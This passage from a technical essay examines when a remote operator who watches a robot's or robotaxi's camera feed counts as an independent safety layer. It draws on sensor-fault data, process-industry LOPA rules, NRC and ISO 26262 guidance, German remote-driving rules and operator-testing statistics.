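| Pedestrians and cyclists waiting to cross, shuttle in the roundabout | 32% | 35% |

If the shuttle and the roadside sensors were independent, each row would show the same rate twice. Among all nearby pedestrians and cyclists, the roadside sensors did noticeably worse on those the shuttle had missed, even though they had their own power, mounts and viewpoints. One likely reason is that a small, distant person reflects few laser pulses back to any lidar. On the crossings, the roadside sensors did better than usual on the shuttle's misses, probably because those people were hidden from the shuttle but visible from the roadside. The crossings row includes only about 57 misses, and many of them are presumably the same people in successive scans.

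These results come from clear weather, and 10 lidar points on a person don't guarantee that software or an operator will notice the person. In freezing rain, ice blurred the roadside cameras and blocked some lidar beams. The same storm can ice over both the sensors on a robot and those on a lamp post.

The operator also might not receive images from the roadside units. When each unit sent two compressed images at a time over 5G, the average delay was 2.2 seconds and 64% of the messages were lost. Lists of detected objects arrived in 24 milliseconds with no losses, so the working system sends those. The operator would then see a second machine's interpretation. It comes from different sensors, which is useful, but a person the roadside software misses won't appear on the list. Calling up ordinary video from one roadside camera, preferably over a cable, should be much easier than having every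 unit send images at once.

This arrangement needs eight units for one roundabout, so it suits a few dangerous junctions better than a whole city. Elsewhere, a robot might use the view from a nearby vehicle. If the robot is facing the sun, a car facing the other way may provide a view without glare and without extra hardware. But if that car belongs to the same fleet, its software probably has the same weaknesses, so the operator should see its video as well as its list of detected objects.

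People on site can also help, as the ground crew did when they saw the ScanEagle stall, but they need to know what counts as a problem and have a quick way to reach the operator or stop the robot. The cameras on Austin's school buses had a good view of Waymo's illegal passes, but a recording that reaches the company days later is too late to prevent the pass it shows.

### A data path that reveals frozen and late images

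Even with one shared camera, engineers can give the operator video that hasn't passed through the perception software. Processing the raw sensor data separately for the operator gives more protection but requires a second processor. A recorder on the robot can also save the operator's copy, which would help later investigators.

To help the operator detect a freeze or delay, engineers can number and timestamp each frame so that the console warns when the numbers stop rising or the timestamps fall too far behind. Where they add these marks affects which faults the console can detect. *TeleMultiStream* (Lv, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends video from several robot cameras to a headset and gives each frame an identity after compression, so engineers can trace it through the network, decoder and display. But if the camera kept returning the same old image, each copy would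 get a new identity and appear to be a new frame.

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, software writes the time into a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the image before compression, and the receiving computer reads it back. This timestamp goes through the same compression and decoding as the rest of the image, but it can't reveal a camera that froze before the software added the time.

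*Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted robot with an arm, also distinguishes between when the camera took an image and when the image became available to the software, so it calls for measuring the camera's delay with a timed flash in the camera's view. It also gives each restart of the system its own label, because old and new frames could otherwise be hard to tell apart after a counter reset to zero.

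A similar flash could run continuously as a test signal. A tiny lamp at the edge of the lens could be set on or off at random ten times a second, and the operator's console could check that the picture matches the lamp's pattern. A frozen picture has a one-in-two chance of matching each time, so its chance of passing for a whole second is about 1 in 1,000. This tests everything from the sensor to the console. It doesn't show that the middle of the lens is clean, and strong sunlight might drown out the lamp.

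The console must also make it obvious when the video freezes. In *VISTA* (2026), a test of video for remote surgery, the receiver repeats the last good frame when it can't decode a new one, and logs the event as a freeze. This is a sensible way to measure a network, but a repeated frame without a visible warning could mislead an operator. VISTA's picture-quality scores also exclude repeated frames, so anyone choosing a video link needs to check the freeze count too, because a link could score well while freezing often.

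Detection boxes need frame numbers too. *Zephyron* requires every detection to keep the identity of the image it came from, because a box drawn over a later image can be wrong even when both look plausible. If a cyclist is crossing at 5 metres a second and the box is 200 milliseconds older than the video, the box will be a metre behind the cyclist, and an operator might mistake it for a false detection.

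*Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Chakraborty, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach to delay. The system generates images of what a farm robot should be seeing now, to help its supervisor follow it through dense rows of crops. These images may well be better than delayed video for steering, but a supervisor who is checking for people also needs the last real frame, with its age shown beside it.

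To decide how old is too old, *Zephyron* considers the delay in sending a command, the robot's braking and a margin for error. With a person in the loop, the operator's reaction time has to be added:

```
clear distance needed = speed × (image age + reaction time + command delay)
                        + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin
```

A delivery robot moving at 1.8 metres a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 4.5 metres of clear pavement to stop if the image is 0.3 seconds old, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the safety margin is 0.3 metres. If the image is a second older, the robot needs 6.3 metres. The robot should slow down automatically when the image gets too old, because the operator may not notice in time.

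These checks cost little compared with new sensors, and sending more views needn't add much delay on a good connection. Lv and colleagues measured a typical delay from scene to headset of 66 to 94 milliseconds with three video streams, depending on resolution and compression type. A mobile network would add to that delay.

### Looking before the robot suggests an answer

A look-first procedure can reduce the chance that an operator copies the robot's mistake. The operator sees the plain video and marks any people or obstacles before the robot's detection boxes and planned path appear. The console then highlights any differences, such as a person the operator marked at the kerb where the robot has no box.

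The console needs to enforce this order, because instructions alone didn't stop some mammography clinicians from treating a missing mark as reassurance. Recording the operator's first answer would show when the robot's interpretation had changed their mind. But an operator who expects the robot's help in a moment could still search less carefully.

Permanently hiding the overlay would probably be a mistake, since correct boxes helped people in the foggy shuttle-bus simulation. A look-first procedure is meant to keep that benefit while having the operator judge the scene once before the boxes appear. It is untested with remote operators, but a company could test it fairly cheaply by replaying the same scenes with the overlay shown either before or after the operator's first judgment, including some scenes with missing boxes.

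The main drawback is that the procedure is slow. Operators can need 20 seconds or more to understand an unfamiliar road scene, so the procedure suits a robot that has stopped safely but cannot help when a child will step into the road in two seconds.

The wording of the request also matters. The operator has to look at the scene to answer "What is in the lane ahead?", but can answer "Is this a school bus with active signals?" with a quick yes or no. However, open questions take longer to answer and are harder for software to interpret. A practical compromise is to have the operator click on everything that could affect the next movement, then answer one simple question at a time. In Austin, the operator could have been asked separately whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its lights were flashing.

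Operators also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". If they have only "yes" and "no" buttons, they have to guess when the picture is washed out. "Cannot tell" should keep the robot still if that is safe, and either show the operator another camera view or bring in a person on site. If it only returns the same question, or counts against the operator's speed record, people will learn to avoid it. Managers could check whether the option is working by seeing if operators choose it more often when the picture is bad, such as in fog.

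A second operator on the same feed helps only when the first overlooks a hazard that the feed shows. Suppose the feed doesn't show the hazard in 10% of cases, and each operator independently overlooks 10% of the hazards it does show. One operator then misses 19% of hazards, and two miss 10.9%. Adding more operators can't bring the rate below 10%, so a company might do better to spend the second salary on another view of the scene. If it does use two operators, the second should answer before seeing the first one's answer.

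### Asking for help when the robot is confident

All of these measures assume that somebody is looking, which in remote assistance usually depends on the robot asking for help.

Random checks would reduce risk very little. If Waymo's 70 or so agents did nothing but watch its 3,000 cars at random, someone would be watching each car about 2.3% of the time, which limits the risk reduction factor to about 1.02. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often the robot makes mistakes.

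It would be more efficient for the robot to request a person at set places or stages of a task, however confident it is. A delivery robot could wait for approval at every busy crossing. The bolt-tightening system by Pagliara and colleagues works this way. Its operator can also see the forces and torques at the tool, which could reveal a crossed thread that a camera can't show. But the robot has to wait for each approval, and operators who approve a hundred safe crossings in a row may not look properly at the next one.

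A request for help can also come from a source that senses the scene separately. *ITS Fairy* (2026) describes roadside equipment that selects what help to send a vehicle by comparing the vehicle's reports of what it has perceived with the equipment's own sensing. A pedestrian missing from those reports can therefore trigger help even when the vehicle registers no uncertainty. The help goes to the vehicle's collision-avoidance software, but the same comparison could be used to alert an operator.

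The *ITS Fairy* tests simulated merging lanes and junctions where buildings hid other vehicles but didn't interrupt the radio link. On a real street, a building that blocks the view might also weaken the radio signal. The comparison also needs accurate positions and clocks, because an error in either could make one pedestrian look like two, or two like one. If the alert comes a second before a collision, the vehicle has to brake without waiting for the operator.

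### Who may overrule whom

An operator watching dark video may dismiss a person the robot's lidar correctly detected. To prevent this, a company could require a second source, such as a thermal camera or a roadside view, to show that the space is empty before the robot is allowed to ignore the detection.

Suppose robots stop 1,000 times for doubtful objects, of which 990 are phantoms and 10 are real. If operators with poor video wrongly dismiss 20% of the real ones, robots will drive towards two real objects. If a second source independently misses 10% of the real ones, requiring it to confirm that the space is clear before a robot moves lowers the expected number to 0.2. But if it can't confirm this in 5% of the phantom cases, about 50 robots stay stuck until somebody helps them another way. This is probably a good trade on a quiet street, but less clearly so where a stuck vehicle blocks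 an ambulance.

The robot can limit the operator in other ways, such as through shared control. Brecht and colleagues cite studies in which shared control reduced collisions compared with plain remote driving. The protection depends on the robot having correct data, and the Watchkeeper drone had incorrect data when it refused commands from the ground.

Limits on speed and force help when both the robot and the operator are wrong. The arm in Pagliara and colleagues' system yields when it meets resistance, so a misaligned part needn't lead to excessive force. A bumper switch or force sensor works even when the camera is dirty, but it responds only after contact, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough for contact to be harmless.

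When the robot and operator disagree, it is better to identify which source should work in the current conditions, check that its data is fresh, and look for a view that would settle the matter than to take a majority vote among the sensors. On an unlit road, two cameras that show only darkness could outvote the one lidar that has detected a pedestrian. Until the disagreement is settled, either the robot or the operator should be able to slow the robot down, but neither alone should be able to rule out a possible person in its path.

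Stopping is usually the safe choice while this happens, but sometimes it creates a danger. A car may be on a level crossing or in a fast lane just beyond a bend. A humanoid may be holding a pan of boiling water or helping someone out of a chair, and a two-legged robot that cuts its power may fall. According to Brecht and colleagues, the main industry standard requires driverless vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition" before their automated system disengages. This is a stopped state with as little risk as possible, so a live railway track is clearly a poor place for it.

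A rough rule is to compare the expected harm of stopping with the harm of hitting a person. If a company judges that stopping in a certain place does one-hundredth as much harm, the robot should stop there whenever the chance of hitting someone exceeds 1%. On a quiet pavement, where stopping may do only a ten-thousandth as much harm, a 0.01% chance is enough to justify stopping. Moving slowly to a safer place is often better than stopping or carrying on, since low speed reduces both the chance of hitting someone and the injury if it happens. The company should make these choices in advance for each kind of place and task, because an operator who has just joined won't have time to make them.

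### A humanoid in a kitchen

If a home humanoid is carrying a large pot while a toddler crawls towards its feet, the pot can hide the child from the cameras in the robot's head. The perception software and the remote operator both rely on those cameras, so neither can detect the child. A sharper head camera wouldn't help, because the pot would still block its view.

A camera high in a corner of the room would probably show the child, but it would also show everything else the family does. A low-resolution depth or thermal sensor is a reasonable compromise, because it can show that a small person is on the floor without recording a face. It should send data only while an operator is connected or the robot is moving. The owner should be able to cover the sensor, and the robot could be set not to carry hot or heavy things in that room while it is covered.

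A fixed room sensor won't suit every task. In the experiment by Dufek and colleagues, good views covered 77% of the dome around an object for reaching it, but only 7% for picking it up. A camera on the robot's wrist is better placed to follow its fingers. The operator would use the room sensor to look for people and the wrist camera to handle the pot.

Many homes should have enough bandwidth. Two head cameras and a wrist camera need 24 megabits a second in total, at 8 each, and a low-resolution room sensor adds little. Fitting a sensor in every room costs more, so a company might begin with the kitchen and the stairs. Force limits and a stop button within the owner's reach would still be necessary. A toddler can't be expected to use the button, and if someone presses it while the robot is holding boiling water, the robot should stand still and keep its grip.

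### A car at a junction

A robotaxi waiting to turn at dusk may face low sun and a van that hides part of a pedestrian crossing. A thermal camera with its own window may show a person hidden by the glare, but only a view from another position will show anyone behind the van. If the car is waiting safely, the operator has time to look at the plain video, call up a roadside camera and say if they still can't tell whether anyone is there.

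Four ordinary cameras and a thermal camera would need about 40 megabits a second if each used 8. This is within the average upload speeds measured in Minneapolis, but the signal sometimes drops. The test car's video delay also rose by up to 85% when its connection switched between mobile masts. Sending two views at full quality and the rest at low quality would use less bandwidth, and connecting through two mobile carriers might also help. A lidar's raw data would exceed the available upload speed.

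Roadside cameras also raise a privacy concern because they record everyone who passes, including people who never agreed to ride in a robotaxi. The company or city could delete the video unless an operator had used it. Thermal cameras add a cost per car and roadside units add one per junction, so the cheaper choice depends on the size of the fleet and the number of junctions that cause trouble.

If the same car is moving at 30 miles an hour and nobody is watching, the operator's extra views won't help in time, so the thermal camera should also feed an automatic emergency brake that doesn't rely on the main perception software. For fast vehicles, this may be a better use of the money than improving the operator's screen.

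The table below shows which failures each measure can reduce, compared with giving the operator only the robot's own video with its overlays. The entries in every column except "Robot never asks" are for an operator who is watching and has time to act.

| Measure | Dirt or fault in the robot's camera | Glare, darkness or fog | Hidden object | Frozen or late image | Software misreads a good image | Robot never asks | Operator dismisses a real object |
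|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operator camera | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Thermal camera with its own window | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Lidar or radar display | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Room, roadside or drone camera | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Person on site who can reach the operator | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
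| Plain video taken before the perception software | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frame numbers and timestamps | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Random test light in the camera's view | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Look first, open questions and "cannot tell" | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Second operator on the same feed | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
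| Requests triggered by place, task or roadside sensors | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Second source required before dismissing an object | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

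## What must be shown before an operator is credited as an independent layer?

A thermal camera or a roadside view removes some of the faults that a robot shares with its operator, but a company still has to decide how much risk reduction it may claim for having the operator watch. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations have used people to back up automatic systems for decades, and their engineers check where an operator's information comes from before crediting that operator with any reduction in risk. Germany's new rules for remote driving specify the operator's view in detail, but they don't require it to be separate from the vehicle's sensors.

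### Why an alarm on the failed sensor earns no credit

Refineries and chemical plants use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, such as a level gauge sticking, and multiplies this by the probability that each protection fails. This is the product rule again, so it works only if the failures are independent. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by the method's originators, the arithmetic is valid if analysts follow LOPA's rigid rules, and even then gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

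According to the process-safety firm Primatech, a protection must at least be effective, independent and auditable to count as an independent protection layer. To be independent, it has to work equally well whether or not the event that started the trouble has happened.

Suppose one gauge controls the flow into a tank and also triggers the high-level alarm. The gauge sticks once in ten years, and operators fail to act on 1 alarm in 10. A stuck gauge never triggers its alarm, so the operators have nothing to act on and the tank overflows once in ten years, rather than the once in a century obtained by multiplying the two figures. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives Buncefield as a real case and says that an operator's response to an alarm should never be the last defence against significant harm.

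The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* credits an extra function of the plant's ordinary control system only if that function's sensor is independent of the one involved in the original failure. In an example from GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a low-level alarm counts because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, so it still works when the controller fails. The lens and its cover are a robot's equivalent of the connection to the vessel.

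By this rule, an operator who sees only the robot's camera feed gets no credit as an independent layer when mud gets on that camera. The same operator might get credit when the software misreads a clean image, because a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another, as Primatech notes.

Plants also limit how much credit they give. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, caps the risk reduction factor for the ordinary control system at 10, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a survey of more than 200 practitioners, notes that some companies give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of 100.

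Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* recommends crediting only one alarm per event in most cases, because one operator usually handles them all from one screen. It makes an exception where a separate sensor alerts a different person, such as a tanker driver who can close the valve on the truck. By the same reasoning, a second remote operator watching the same feed would get no credit for camera faults, but a person on the pavement with a stop button might.

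Many protection layers are only partly independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) examines layers that are "almost" independent, for example because they share a power supply or stand where one fire could disable both. It analyses them with fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into a large one. Two cameras with separate windows on one bracket would need the same analysis.

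### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worries that a hidden design defect in a digital control system could disable several safety functions at once. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the NRC's current policy. The control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it, meaning "unlikely to be subject to the same CCF" (common-cause failure). Operators use them to monitor the plant and start critical safety functions, such as cooling the core. A plant may propose a different approach if its design is equally safe.

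The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, lists what a plant must show before it can credit an operator's action. A human-factors evaluation must show that the action is feasible and reliable, and the operator must have enough time to perform it. The supporting equipment, including the displays and controls, must work under the conditions of the emergency and be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the automatic system.

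The guidance also recommends connecting manual controls downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that a defect can't block the operator's command. On a robot, the stop command would reach the brakes without passing through the planner. The operator's video, by contrast, needs to branch off upstream of anything that might corrupt it.

One of the NRC's examples resembles a remote operator's situation. If a plant replaces its alarm panel with a digital one, a defect might leave the automatic protections working but prevent operators from seeing that something is wrong. The analyst can then assume that the operators fail with a probability of 1. A lower figure needs technical justification, such as other indicators that would let them diagnose the problem. For a robot, the equivalent is to assume a conditional miss rate of 100% for a shared fault until the company shows that the operator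 has another source of information.

The guidance covers hidden design defects, so it doesn't address mud or fog. A second pressure gauge is much easier to provide than a second view of a street. The NRC mentions a published method for scoring how diverse two systems are, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it shouldn't be the only basis for a decision.

### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

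ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in car electronics and software. Under its 2018 edition, engineers who rely on two elements being independent have to look for dependent failures between them. These include common-cause failures and cascades, in which the failure of one element makes the other fail. The engineers look for anything that couples the two, such as a shared power supply or input, and then remove the link or show that it is under control.

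This analysis matters most when a company splits a strict safety requirement between two elements and builds each one less rigorously than if that element had to meet the requirement alone. The standard allows this only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

For a remote operator, the analysis would follow the feed from the lens along both branches and immediately identify the camera as a shared input. But the standard deals with electrical and electronic equipment and has no method for estimating how often a person misjudges a bad picture. Low sun can also blind a camera that is working as designed, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. A company that follows both standards would still need separate evidence about its operators.

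### What the newest vehicle rules require

Germany's federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) regulates remote driving, in which the operator is legally the driver, through its *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The ordinance doesn't cover remote assistance. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and lapses after five years, a period that the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes as a trial. An operator may drive only one vehicle at a time, at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

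For cars and light vans, the display must show at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. It must let the operator clearly identify moving and stationary objects and their paths, even in darkness and poor visibility. An ordinary camera may well fail that requirement in fog, so companies could be pushed towards thermal cameras.

The total delay, from camera to screen and from the operator's command back to the car, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it rises to 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour must slow to 40. If the delay persists, the same calculation is repeated from 40, and the car must slow to 32.

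The ordinance requires a backup data connection and an emergency brake that is not functionally identical to the system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. But no clause requires the operator's cameras to be separate from the sensors that the emergency brake uses. The safety concept, which has to follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, should cover shared cameras, but the ordinance doesn't mention them. It does require a daily camera test before driving begins, but that test can't detect mud that lands on a lens later in the day.

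The German insurers' association, GDV, complained that the draft contained very few requirements for the operator's workstation, and that most of the specific ones, such as the field of view, came from the rules for a driver in the vehicle. This may explain the missing clause, because such a driver already has a direct view.

Two other provisions would help with testing. The vehicle's keeper must regularly check each operator's performance, for example in a simulator. After any change to the remote-driving system, the vehicle must stay off public roads until the federal motor transport authority agrees.

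In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the version for type approval on 28 July. Countries have six months from then to object, so it won't count as adopted before late January 2027. Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

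The draft rules for automated driving are vague about remote operators. According to a submission summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the proposed regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, and that the software keeps the whole driving task while it receives support. Both proposals concern definitions and don't address sensors shared by the software and the operator, so manufacturers or approval authorities will probably have to raise that question in the safety case.

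Australia has considered regulating remote assistance as well as remote driving. The National Transport Commission's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024) warns that remote operation can add risks such as poor connections, cyberattacks, power cuts and unfit or badly trained operators. It does not list a sensor fault that misleads both the vehicle and the operator.

### Is remote assistance a safety layer at all?

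Some companies would reply that these tests don't apply to them. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the industry's view that assistants only give advice, while the computer does the driving and is responsible for safety. This position is consistent if a company has shown that its robots are safe enough without operators' help, because it then doesn't need to prove that the operators are independent. Motional takes roughly this position, but Waymo's is less clear because it has called its remote assistance a "safety redundancy".

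Koopman argues that what matters is whether an operator's decision can hurt someone, even if the operator has no steering wheel. A remote assistant may have to decide whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. In January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury.

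Koopman is right that an operator's wrong answer can cause harm, but this doesn't make the operator a safety layer. A company that claims no protection from its operators must still count the accidents they might cause. In LOPA terms, the wrong answer is an initiating event, and something else has to protect against it. The vehicle's own collision check may not be enough if it relies on the same faulty view of the scene.

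Bad pictures may also account for a disproportionate share of the wrong answers. Suppose robots correctly stop and ask for help 1,000 times, 100 of them with a dirty lens. If operators wrongly tell the robot to go in 5% of the dirty-lens cases and 0.5% of the others, they send it into danger about 9.5 times, 5 of them with a dirty lens. None of this would have happened if the robots had stayed stopped. Operators can therefore add risk when the lens is dirty, and the company has to measure that risk even if it claims no credit for operators in those cases.

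Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for bad driving even when the vehicle followed an operator's bad advice, and would require either the computer or a qualified human to be fully in charge at any moment. This would give companies a strong reason to find out how often their operators are wrong.

### Testing operators with faults they don't expect

Recordings of real misses show how operators perform on past failures, but some dangerous faults are too rare to have left many recordings. A company can create more by injecting faults into raw sensor data from ordinary trips, using another source to establish where the people and obstacles really were. It injects each fault at the point where it would occur in the robot. For example, it adds simulated mud or a frozen frame before the video splits between the robot's perception system and the operator.

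The company next runs its current perception software on the altered data and keeps the scenes in which the software misses the hazard, so the result is a conditional miss rate. It then sends the altered video, with the usual compression and delay, to an operator on an ordinary shift who believes it comes from a live robot. Operators should know that their work includes drills, but not when. The drills should include plenty of scenes without hazards to discourage operators from stopping every robot as a precaution.

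An operator counts as catching the fault if their response would have prevented the harm. Stopping because the picture is too hazy to judge should count, and so should answering "cannot tell" if that keeps the robot still. Testers should record the reason for each response, so that a stop for a phantom object doesn't count as noticing a real pedestrian.

A case counts as a miss, with no need to test the operator, if the robot would never have asked for help or would have acted before the answer came. According to Koopman, the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had alerted its operations centre but didn't wait for a reply before pulling over.

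Replayed video can't respond to steering, so tests of remote drivers need a simulator or a closed track. Simulated faults may look different from real ones. Testing operators with real mud on a few lenses would show whether they find simulated mud easier to recognise.

### How many trials are enough?

If an operator's true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

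```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n
```

Thirty trials without a miss support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without a miss. The company has to decide before the test begins whether to allow any misses, and allowing them increases the number of trials needed.

| Misses allowed | Trials to show a rate below 10% | Trials to show a rate below 1% |
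|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each type of failure separately, because a hundred trials with misread images provide no evidence about frozen video. For 12 types, the company would need about 350 trials to support 10% and 3,600 to support 1%. With 60 operators and one surprise trial per operator each week, 350 trials would take about six weeks and 3,600 would take more than a year. By then the robot's software would probably have changed, and the results might no longer apply.

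A short test can also reject good operators. If their true miss rate is 5%, below the 10% limit, they have a 77% chance of at least one miss in 29 trials. The opposite error, passing operators who should fail, becomes more likely when a company tests many types. If the true rate were exactly 10% for all 12, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one passed by luck.

The trials also need to be independent. Thirty drills with one alert operator, or thirty operators watching the same easy scene, provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. A company should spread the trials across operators, places and times of day, including the last hour of a night shift.

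### Credit by type of failure

None of the rules above contains a scheme for crediting remote operators, so the one below is inferred from them. It takes the scenario-by-scenario test and the cap of 10 from the process industry. Like the NRC, it assumes that operators fail until a company shows otherwise. ISO 26262's dependent failure analysis would show which faults reach the operator's view.

An operator gets no credit, and the calculation uses a miss rate of 100%, if the failure removes the information from their view, if nobody is looking, or if the company hasn't tested that type of failure. An operator gets partial credit if the failure damages the picture but leaves a useful clue, such as visible haze. The calculation then uses the upper bound on the miss rate from the test. For example, 8 misses in 30 trials give an upper bound of about 43%, which supports a risk reduction factor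 of 2.3.

Full credit, a factor of 10, requires information that reaches the operator by a route the failure can't affect, and a test that puts the upper bound on the operator's miss rate below 10%. Capping credit at 10 seems wise for now, although some companies will want to claim a factor of 100 after 300 successful trials, as some plants do for alarms. At miss rates near 1%, a shared cause that nobody thought to test could easily matter more than all the tested ones.

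The first column of credits assumes that the operator is watching plain video from the robot's cameras, except in the last two rows.

| Failure | Most credit the operator could earn | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Software misreads a clear image | Full | Already at the maximum |
| Dirt or glare | Partial | A separate sensor that still works in those conditions |
| Frozen video while the robot is stationary | None | A test light or another way to reveal the freeze |
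| Object hidden behind a van | None, unless the operator stops for the obstruction itself | A view from another position |
| Software misreads a clear image, but the operator has only a reconstructed scene | None | Plain video |
| Robot doesn't ask and nobody is watching | None | A request triggered by place or by another sensor |

To combine the credits, the company weights the miss rate for each type of failure by that type's share of the robot's misses. Suppose 60% are misread images with full credit (a 10% miss rate), 30% are dirt or glare with a credited miss rate of 43%, and 10% are hidden objects with no credit. The overall miss rate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 1, or about 29%, so the risk reduction factor is 3.5. If a separate sensor earned full credit for dirt and glare, the factor would rise to 5.3. Without that sensor, if the operator looked only when the robot requested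 help, and it did so in half of its failures of each type, the factor would be about 1.6.

### A sample argument

The claims and evidence belong in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable patterns for such arguments. The patterns mark where a claim needs further evidence that people can trust it, and the guidance calls for engineers to look for common causes throughout development. The patterns cover the whole autonomous system, whereas the invented example below covers only one narrow claim about a remote operator.

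A delivery robot stops at every marked crossing and waits for approval from an operator, who sees plain video. The company wants full credit for the operator as a safeguard against one type of failure, in which the software misreads a clear image of a pedestrian. Its main claim, which requires every supporting claim to hold, is that at marked crossings, operators prevent at least 90% of the cases in which this error would send the robot into a pedestrian's path.

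| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An operator looks before every crossing | Tests showing that the robot can't cross without approval, and logs of every crossing | A setting or map error that lets it cross unapproved |
| The software's error can't alter the operator's picture | A diagram of both data paths, a dependent failure analysis, and injected errors that leave the video unchanged | An overlay whose missing box reassures the operator |
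| Operators notice the pedestrian | No more than 1 miss in 46 unannounced trials, across many operators and scenes | Drills that operators can recognise |
| The operator's answer takes effect in time | Measured delays, and a stop command that works when the planner has crashed | An approval that remains valid after the scene has changed |
| Wrong approvals don't cancel the benefit | The rate at which operators send the robot forward when it was right to wait | Pressure to answer quickly |
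| The claims remain true | New trials after changes to the software, cameras or display, and reviews of real incidents | An update without a new test |

The fourth claim needs particular care because a pedestrian can step onto the crossing just after the operator approves it. The approval should expire within a few seconds, and the operator should keep watching until the robot reaches the other side.

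The argument should also list the cases in which the company claims no credit for the operator. Here, these are a pedestrian behind a parked van, frozen video and, until the company has tested it, mud on the lens. A reviewer could then see that the robot needs some other protection in those cases, such as a lower speed or a bumper that stops it on contact.

A company that tested each of its 60 operators with one surprise trial a week would complete the 46 trials needed for the third claim in less than a week.
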